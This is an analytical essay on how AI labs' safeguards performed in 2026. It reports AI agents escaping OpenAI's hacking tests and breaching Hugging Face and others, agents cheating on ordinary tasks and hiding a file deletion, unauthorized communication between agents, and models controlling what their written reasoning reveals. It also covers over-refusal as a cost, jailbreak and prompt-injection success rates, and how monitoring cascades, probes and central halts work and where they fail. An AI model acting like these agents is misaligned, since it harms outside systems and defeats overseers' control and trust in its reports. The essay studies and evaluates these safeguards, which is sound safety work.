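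Leaving reasoning alone may also fail to keep it informative. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody noticed at its release because a test for this didn't exist yet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI told Mills (2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*) that this was unintentional. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. A lab that protects readable reasoning therefore still needs monitors that don't depend on it.

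### How much room Google's framework leaves

Google's policy on severe risks is the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes it as a set of protocols for detecting when a model reaches certain capability levels and for preparing plans in advance to reduce the risk. Google must do both, but it can decide how many layers of safeguards to use. Like the other frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, Google's contained no measurable target for safeguards.

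The framework also addresses misuse by people more fully than misbehavior by the model. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), version 3 covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, but takes only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Readable reasoning matters most for misalignment, so Google's refusal to penalize reasoning is probably based more on its researchers' judgment than on a firm rule in the framework.

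Google uses more layers than this broad wording requires. Its report on Argon covers safety training, safeguards that act while the model is running, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, controls on the model's own actions, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. The report assesses the risk of manipulation, but it evaluates misuse safeguards only for cyberattacks and weapons. Google may have judged that Argon didn't need special protection against manipulation, which would be a lean choice about scope alongside a fairly robust design for the other two harms.

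## xAI's narrow filters and the repairs that followed

xAI, the developer of Grok, also concentrates its published safeguards on weapons, and it treats refusing too much as a danger in its own right. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used Grok to make huge numbers of sexualized images of women and children on the social network X. xAI's safety framework doesn't name that harm. The company has since become part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

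### Refusal training, a reminder and a filter

xAI (2025) set out its approach in a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. Its most basic safeguard is to train and instruct Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes risking severe harm to others. Both conditions matter. If a request might be innocent, or the harm would be minor, this rule doesn't require a refusal.

xAI also puts a reminder of the policy in the system prompt. With the reminder, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model reasons explicitly about the policy and refuses far more harmful requests. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) adds that the reminder reduces the amount of safety training needed and makes the model less likely to invent rules that don't exist. It uses almost no computing, since the model only has to read some extra text.

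The third layer is a set of input classifiers, which xAI calls filters. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists filters for biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. An input filter uses less compute than Anthropic's exchange classifier because it doesn't process the model's answers, but it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looks harmless.

The current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect in June, covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. xAI can add other risks. It promises "redundant layers of safeguards" at the steps where someone building a weapon would most need help.

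One change in wording made the weapons protections look narrower. In 2025, heightened safeguards applied to prompts that posed a foreseeable risk of large-scale violence. In 2026 they apply to prompts that demonstrate an intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction, and a careful attacker will try to hide that intent.

xAI's own tests give much better results for chat than for agents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful chat requests, and with only 1–2% when the user added a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, a test that asks agents to carry out tasks such as fraud and harassment, the violation rate was 30%. Attackers who hid instructions in material the agent was reading succeeded 33% of the time. xAI said it would explore further measures for agents, such as real-time monitoring.

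Outsiders have found it hard to judge the filters. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critique of four labs' claims about biology, objected that xAI didn't explain what its filters were or how well they worked. The Grok 4.1 card does describe a filter test, but only with single prompts about restricted chemistry and biology. It also corrects earlier cards, which had presented results as multilingual when xAI had evaluated only the English prompts.

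xAI has often added safeguards after a problem became public. Its first draft framework, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), proposed filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction in February 2025. Later that month, users reported that Grok 3 had given detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025) records that xAI then partly fixed this. In July, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described criticism of the company for launching Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation. The model card followed in August.

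### The case for restraint

*Biosecurity at the frontier*, which xAI published in September 2026, contains the company's best argument for a lean design. When a model refuses routine biology requests, health workers and researchers lose help with work such as detecting outbreaks early. xAI considers this risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use".

A filter that reacts to words such as "toxin" will mostly block legitimate scientists, because they are most of the people who write about toxins. It will also miss an attacker who avoids the word. Adding more filters of the same kind blocks more scientists and still misses that attacker. A model that opens the attached files and works out what an experiment would produce can make fewer of both errors, without a second model running beside it.

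Some independent evidence supports this. LatchBio, a company that tests AI models on biological work, gave Grok 4.6 routine tasks and dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research, some with mislabeled files. Grok refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model scored above 50% on both. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* describes Grok declining a task whose innocent cover story conflicted with the attached file. Grok helped with experiments to neutralize toxins but not to redesign them.

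Nearly all of these refusals came from the model itself, whereas separate moderation systems did most of the refusing in the other models LatchBio had assessed. This is a success for the lean approach, and it came quickly. LatchBio found earlier versions of Grok 4.6 significantly worse. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, and xAI announced the better results on September 1.

But Grok still failed to refuse about 41% of the disguised tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried three times would get help at least once 79% of the time. A second independent layer that stopped half of the remaining attempts would reduce that chance to about 50%. In practice an attacker learns from each failure, so both figures are probably too low.

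*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, reported that testers could cheaply break the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those on two rival models held.

The claim that the two risks are equally serious is also hard to accept without numbers. One refused question about vaccines does less harm than one successful attack. The total harms could be equal if refusals were common enough and attacks rare enough, but xAI doesn't estimate how often either happens. LatchBio's combined score gives refusals and completed work similar weight, so it suits a company that shares xAI's view. A lab that feared an epidemic more would reasonably prefer a model that refused 90% of the disguised tasks, even if it completed fewer routine ones.

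### Sexualized images on X

xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press. People could take a photograph of someone they knew, or a stranger, and ask Grok in a few words to change it. Many asked it to undress the person.

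Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters on images of women and sometimes minors in revealing bikinis or underwear, or in degrading poses. One group of researchers estimated about 3 million sexualized images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

xAI first limited image generation to paying customers. This probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but it didn't prevent any particular image. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that it "simply made that generation profitable". Later in January, xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualized images of real people, and had blocked such content in places where it was illegal. Virginia alleges that people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the company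 was slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks.

Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026, last updated January 22) after testing the app, the website and the Grok account on X.

Virginia also points to Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Assuming good intent is sensible when a programmer asks about a security flaw, but much less so when a user wants to undress a real person in a photograph, because the harm comes from that person's lack of consent, whatever the user intends. xAI's general rule of refusing only when criminal intent is clear was therefore badly suited to this tool.

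Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. American lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. The European Commission began an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one of them, X described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

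### Costs already paid and cases still open

The clearest costs so far are commercial. Grok temporarily lost access to two countries, and xAI limited image generation to paying users. The legal costs are harder to determine.

Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (May 2026) reported that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses by December 2025, only some of which might relate to Grok's images. In August 2026, MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* gave a lower figure for losses that the company considered probable and could reasonably estimate. Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) attributed the company's legal costs to disputes over privacy and intellectual property as well as the images.

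These sums are accounting estimates, not payments, and SpaceX's totals don't show how much relates to the images. The break-even rule can still be applied roughly. If a tenth of the $354 million related to the images, any safeguard that prevented them for less than about $35 million would have paid for itself, even without counting the harm to the people pictured.

SpaceX also told investors that it could lose access to markets because of the official inquiries, as The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expected to lose access.

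The largest government cases remain undecided. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants the companies to pay $2,500 for each willful violation and give up any profits from the alleged violations. As of December 3, the European investigation was still open. The European Union's separate ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect that week.

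xAI places the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, called this the first such case, and noted that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that argued the opposite. In reply to Virginia and Oregon, the company called sexual images of minors "abhorrent". It said that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

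### Staffing and Musk's statements

The best evidence about safety work inside xAI is a Washington Post report, cited by Vergnolle and based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Other staff at X may also have dealt with illegal images, but two or three people is still a very small group to look for new kinds of misuse, design repairs and check that they work.

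Musk disputed the most serious accusation, saying in January that he knew of no case in which Grok had produced a naked picture of a minor, according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). His statement doesn't address much of what people were complaining about, since Reuters described images of minors in underwear and bikinis.

xAI also seems to have used Grok's looser restrictions as a selling point. The company advertised from the beginning that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". SpaceX later listed the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, among the risks to its business. Jones and Vergnolle both conclude that the weak safeguards were deliberate. The marketing supports their conclusion for adult sexual content in general, but it doesn't prove that anyone at xAI wanted images of children or of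 people who hadn't consented.

### What the cheating rates measure

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published test results that suggest but do not settle which safeguard designs work best. It gave AI agents ordinary tasks and counted how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

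Several of the rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
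| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, even though they share one safety framework. That range is wider than the gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the differences probably depend heavily on how the developer trained each model.

A filter on users' requests would not have helped in this test, because the users asked for nothing harmful. Gray Swan measures protection against weapons misuse separately, by trying to jailbreak the models. Grok's 50.9% result counts against leaving it to work unsupervised and fits xAI's finding that its safeguards were weaker for agents than for chat, but it provides no evidence about the image filters.

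### A lean design with the wrong list

xAI's weapons filters could not have stopped the sexualized images, however accurate they were. More layers against nerve agents would not have helped either. For images of adults, the main mistake was the choice of harms. xAI had not made sexualized pictures of real people a priority, and it was selling a product with fewer restrictions on sexual content.

The images of children are different because xAI had already listed child sexual abuse material among its filtered harms in November 2025, a month before the rollout. A text-only filter may allow a request to put the person in a photograph in a bikini, because detecting that the person is a child requires checking the photograph. A second check on the finished image could have caught what the first one missed. xAI had identified the right harm, but its safeguards seem to have had too little depth.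 If Virginia is right about the app and the website, coverage was also a problem.

A rule against sexualized edits of real people and a check on finished images, applied everywhere Grok makes pictures, would still have been a lean design. xAI didn't have to wait for evidence that it needed these safeguards. Virginia says most major developers had already designed their products to prevent sexualized images. A few hours of testing before the launch would probably have exposed the problem.

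Lean design is partly to blame, because it moves work from before the release to after it. A company that adds safeguards only when someone has shown a need must notice the need quickly and have enough people to respond. The framework xAI issued on December 31 treated public use of Grok on X as a way to find and fix risks fast (xAI, 2025). xAI greatly improved its biology safeguards within weeks, as LatchBio's tests confirmed. With the images, each day of delay let people copy and share more pictures that no later repair could recall.

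## OpenAI's monitoring of its own research models

OpenAI also had to add safeguards after an incident, but its incident was caused by internal research models. In July 2026, agents it was testing compromised systems at Hugging Face. Over the next four months, OpenAI rebuilt how it isolates, monitors and stops its research models. It has given dates for most of the resulting delays and an estimate of the computing involved, so both can be roughly compared with what acting earlier would have required.

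### What OpenAI monitored before July 2026

OpenAI already had a monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), one of the company's models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' reasoning and tool use and referred suspicious cases to people. It reviewed each session after it ended, so it couldn't interrupt misbehavior.

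Monitoring coverage was uneven because OpenAI concentrated on the work it thought riskiest, which was internal use of its most capable models and their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In both cases, highly capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

Many of the controls also judged one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which blocks forbidden actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. This works well enough for short tasks, but an agent that works for days may take thousands of steps that each look acceptable and could together cause harm, as when an employee copies a whole customer database by opening one file at a time.

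OpenAI's models got past these limits both in internal use and in the Hugging Face incident.

After the problems in internal use, OpenAI paused access to the model involved, which it had designed to work alone for very long periods. It then added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI gives no counts and a replayed task doesn't always produce the same misbehavior. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt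 harmless work less often.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, as its security staff were uncovering a much bigger problem, the Hugging Face incident. The new monitor had not been running in the hacking tests behind that incident. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left out its deployment safeguards to measure the most its models could do. That is a good reason to switch off refusals and the classifiers that block hacking, since either would spoil the measurement, but a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor that only checks whether an agent has strayed beyond the exercise.

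OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't grasp the wider significance of the agents' behavior, and the hacking tests resumed within days. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorized internet access and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

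### From a probe to a pause

In the cascade that OpenAI announced on August 18, activation probes check every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, and harder cases move on to investigators that use more computing. The cascade looks for misbehavior by the model, such as unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, whereas Anthropic and Google built theirs to catch dangerous requests from users.

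The investigators read the full history of a task, which addresses the main weakness of the older controls. An investigator that sees only the latest command may not be able to tell whether an agent is opening a file to fix a bug or to collect passwords, but the previous hundred commands will often show which.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting suspicious behavior. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the suspicious behavior begins, or longer if the probes are slow to detect it.

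This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue. Anthropic did something similar when it applied Level 3 because it couldn't rule out a danger, but a mistaken pause wastes much less than mistakenly running a whole set of safeguards. Researchers lose some hours of work, and staff can restart the job. Because the deadline is short, staff will sometimes stop harmless work that they didn't have time to check. How often this happens depends on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI did not include in its announcement.

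As in Anthropic's cascade, the investigators review only what the probes flag, so the system depends heavily on the probes. The probes read a model's internal activity, so they may still work when its written reasoning omits incriminating information. But Anthropic and Google tested detection of harmful user requests. Detecting that a model is exceeding its authority may be harder, because the same action can be allowed in one task and forbidden in another.

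OpenAI first required the new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, underwent reinforcement learning or was tested with tools. When it decided on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. By November it was monitoring everything its frontier models did in research.

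### What the 20% overhead means

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Anthropic and Google both found that probes cost almost nothing to run, so most of OpenAI's added cost probably comes from the investigators.

The fifth applies only to the computing that runs monitored models, not to all of OpenAI's computing. The hypothetical lab that spends $100 million a year on computing would pay $20 million for monitoring only if all of that computing ran monitored models. If it spent $30 million running them, the monitor would cost $6 million, or 6% of the total budget.

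The overhead is an even smaller percentage of the cost of training, because it applies only to inference. In reinforcement learning, a model first attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the lab's computers then adjust the model based on the results. If the two steps needed equal amounts of computing, a 20% overhead on the first would make the whole run 10% more expensive.

The 20% is also an average, and OpenAI says the cost varies substantially by workload. A run that triggers few investigations should cost less than a hacking test, where the assigned work looks suspicious.

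Comparing this figure with the 1.3% calculated for Anthropic's classifiers would be misleading. The classifiers check exchanges for dangerous content about weapons, and most exchanges are plainly harmless. OpenAI's investigators may have to read days of an agent's work and decide whether it had permission for what it did.

OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring's compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company must therefore spend more money or run less research. The estimate of about 20% dates from August, before OpenAI extended the monitoring to all its frontier research, so the current figure may be different.

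### Pauses, migrations and delayed models

Computing was only part of the cost, because OpenAI also stopped or delayed a great deal of work during 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or delayed |
|---|---|
| Late July | Frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet |
| From August 7 | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
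| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release |
| Still on hold on August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| After August 18 | Many Astra training and test workloads, until engineers had moved them to more secure environments |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| By November 18 | Models that needed more time to meet safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra |

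OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the cost. Its engineers restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then had to decide whether each workload could safely resume. They moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a general pause also stops research that might make the next model safer.

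The incident caused only some of these delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said on August 7 it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards during development as well as before release. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI would presumably have had to do some of this work even if the July tests had gone well.

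The September pause followed the breach in which a model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitors detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then spent 11 days investigating and added blocks in two independent layers.

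Detection was much faster than in the summer, when it took weeks, but staff still responded slowly. Under the August rule, staff should pause the work if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, and here they took several times as long. The system may have given this alert a lower priority, or staff may have found it hard to stop a large training job quickly.

Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training, according to Constantin. This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI overreacted, because Anthropic might already have had better controls or might have judged the same risk differently. Anthropic's own testing had also had problems. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, refers readers to an earlier article in the same magazine about Claude escaping a test and breaching three companies.

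In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defenses, as a kind of compensation, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This was a request, so it doesn't count toward what OpenAI has paid.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed changing how it decides whether a training run may continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

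Suppose a lab claims that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the lab. That claim rests on three smaller ones, which are that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it before it did much damage. Each needs its own evidence, such as failed attempts to break out, tests of the monitors on known misbehavior, and timed drills. A reviewer can then attack the weakest claim instead of forming a general impression.

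The September breach would have damaged the first claim in such a case and supported the second. The third would have needed an explanation, since staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. The exercise would also have made people ask whether one weakness could defeat both the isolation and the monitors.

OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behavior nobody has seen before. A lab arguing that a model will keep behaving as it did in tests has much less evidence than an aircraft engineer, who can draw on decades of data about metal fatigue.

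A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that no company had set a measurable target for its safeguards. Without such a target, a safety case can improve the argument but can't show when a lab has done enough, and a team under pressure to restart a run could write a persuasive document based on weak evidence.

### Three stages and a central halt

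In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company's safeguards change over three stages as a model moves towards public release.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
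| External deployment | Individuals and organizations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review between stages. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

OpenAI relies on isolation during the research stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm there. 日本時事新聞 lists three further reasons for strict controls. Research models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than the public does, as when 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves vast numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

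The isolation has three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through, the kind of testing Bunn recommended for guards at nuclear plants. A failed attempt is only limited evidence that the barriers are secure, because the next model may be better at breaking out than the ones that tested them.

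Internal deployment greatly increases risk because the model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can spot it when it doesn't. One method replays records of earlier work by Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI also adds the same classifiers against hacking and biological weapons that the public version has. By default, staff who use Codex must run an automatic review that flags risky actions and sends them back to the user. For external deployment, outsiders also test the model, and OpenAI gave Astra safeguards that also stopped some harmless work.

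OpenAI now automatically pauses a research model's work if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops the work, which connects every research job that runs a model. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The delay occurs because the computers briefly store their permission to run before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

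The time limit for halting a model starts when the decision to halt is made, which can be long after the problem begins. If the September breach happened again and the monitors took the full 15 minutes to notice it, the model would have internet access for about 16 minutes instead of at least two and a half hours. Nearly all of that reduction would come from not waiting for a person to decide. Even an instant halt would leave the model with access for the 15 minutes before the monitors noticed.

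If Control Room goes down, frontier research models stop producing output. This protects against an agent that disables the system, but it also means an ordinary software fault can halt expensive research. OpenAI has accepted a risk of false stops to avoid leaving a powerful model running with no way to stop it.

The November account also says that any employee can propose an incident for publication and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over disclosure. OpenAI says it investigates failures of its safeguards even when they do no harm.

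### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks OpenAI has disclosed far too little. On November 16, he sued the company and its controlling foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The press release gave the number as "at least 80".

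California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate monitoring and that the Hugging Face attack was entirely foreseeable. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports that the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the state alleges in its suit that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 28 of the incidents.

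The count is a poor measure of severity, because an agent that briefly reached a public website and one that broke into a company's servers could each be one of the 80. In late July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, but it had not finished its review. The suit also alleges breaches at schools and government agencies.

OpenAI's own timeline helps the state argue that the attack was foreseeable, because a team inside the company had seen unauthorized internet access in May. It is less clear that the people who approved the July tests knew enough to expect an attack on another company. The lawsuit's broader claim that the models had few or no guardrails also seems exaggerated for the hacking tests, which OpenAI ran in an isolated environment, although the company relied too heavily on that isolation.

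Bonta is asking for damages and a court order to stop the risky practices, according to Focal News' *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and the state still has to prove its claims. If the state wins, OpenAI would pay for more of the harm its research causes to outsiders. Under the break-even rule, a monitor would then be worth buying at a lower level of risk.

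### Would earlier spending have been cheaper?

OpenAI had already built many of the safeguards it left out of the July hacking tests, including the monitor that follows a whole task. The company might have avoided the pauses, the migration and the lawsuit by spending a little more on monitoring in the spring.

A rough calculation gives that idea some support. If the two-week pause idled the same computers that OpenAI would otherwise have monitored, and monitoring adds 20% overhead, each idle day wasted as much computing as five days of monitoring would have used. The whole pause therefore wasted enough computing for 70 days of monitoring. Seventy days before the July 19 alert was May 10, two days before the first event in OpenAI's timeline of the incident. Monitoring that started then and prevented the pause would have saved about as much computing as it used, without counting the engineers'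 time, the delayed models or the damage to Hugging Face.

But nobody could have known to start monitoring on May 10. A year of monitoring uses as much computing as 73 idle days would waste, and the two pauses together lasted about 25 days. If the lab had monitored everything from the previous summer, it would have used more computing on prevention than it lost to the pauses. The lab may also have used the computers for other work during the pauses, in which case it lost less computing than the 25 days suggest.

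Earlier monitoring probably would not have avoided all of these costs, either. Astra's hacking abilities gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down in August. The new monitoring was already in place by the September pause, which began because the monitoring worked. Better isolation might have prevented that pause, but OpenAI would have had to pay for the isolation whenever it built it.

It is also uncertain whether the monitors available in May would have caught the behavior. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that unauthorized communication between agents and complex cheating had both become more common during a run that contributed to the main model. That suggests there was something to detect before the hacking tests began. But before the review, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognizing these behaviors. A monitor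 without those improvements would probably have found less.

The argument for monitoring is much stronger for the hacking tests alone. They were an obvious risk, since OpenAI had asked capable models to break into software and had deliberately loosened their safeguards. Monitoring them would have been a lean safeguard aimed at one dangerous activity. It would have added overhead to only a small share of the company's computing, and the system largely existed already. Even with only a modest chance of stopping the attack, it would very likely have been worth the money.

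OpenAI could provide a firmer figure by publishing what the pauses cost and how much inference the hacking tests used. An even cheaper measure, making sure teams understood each other's findings, might have helped, because the team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May already had an important part of the evidence. If the people who restarted the tests in July had understood what that team had seen, they might have kept the tests off, which would have delayed one set of measurements by a few weeks.

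## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that stop harmless work

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, less than seven weeks after it discovered the Hugging Face incident. It gave the model what it called its strongest safeguards yet and warned customers that these would sometimes stop harmless work. OpenAI expected to block too much at launch and planned to reduce the blocking later.

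### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had earlier been unable to rule out that Astra met this threshold, and by September 1 it had decided that Astra did.

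Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month.

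OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes an exercise in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a web browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It took up to 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

These results are impressive, but they cover two products and the definition refers to many. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI seems to have chosen more protection because some doubt remained, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

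OpenAI planned for two dangers. A malicious user might get Astra to build an attack on a power plant or a bank, or Astra might break into something on its own while working on a harmless task.

OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that its ordinary production safeguards in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident if they had been switched on. If that is right, the incident alone doesn't justify the extra safeguards around Astra, and the better justification is that Astra could do more damage.

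### The layers against malicious users

OpenAI advertises refusal training more heavily than Astra's other improvements. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would get past its earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the improvement isn't just memorization.

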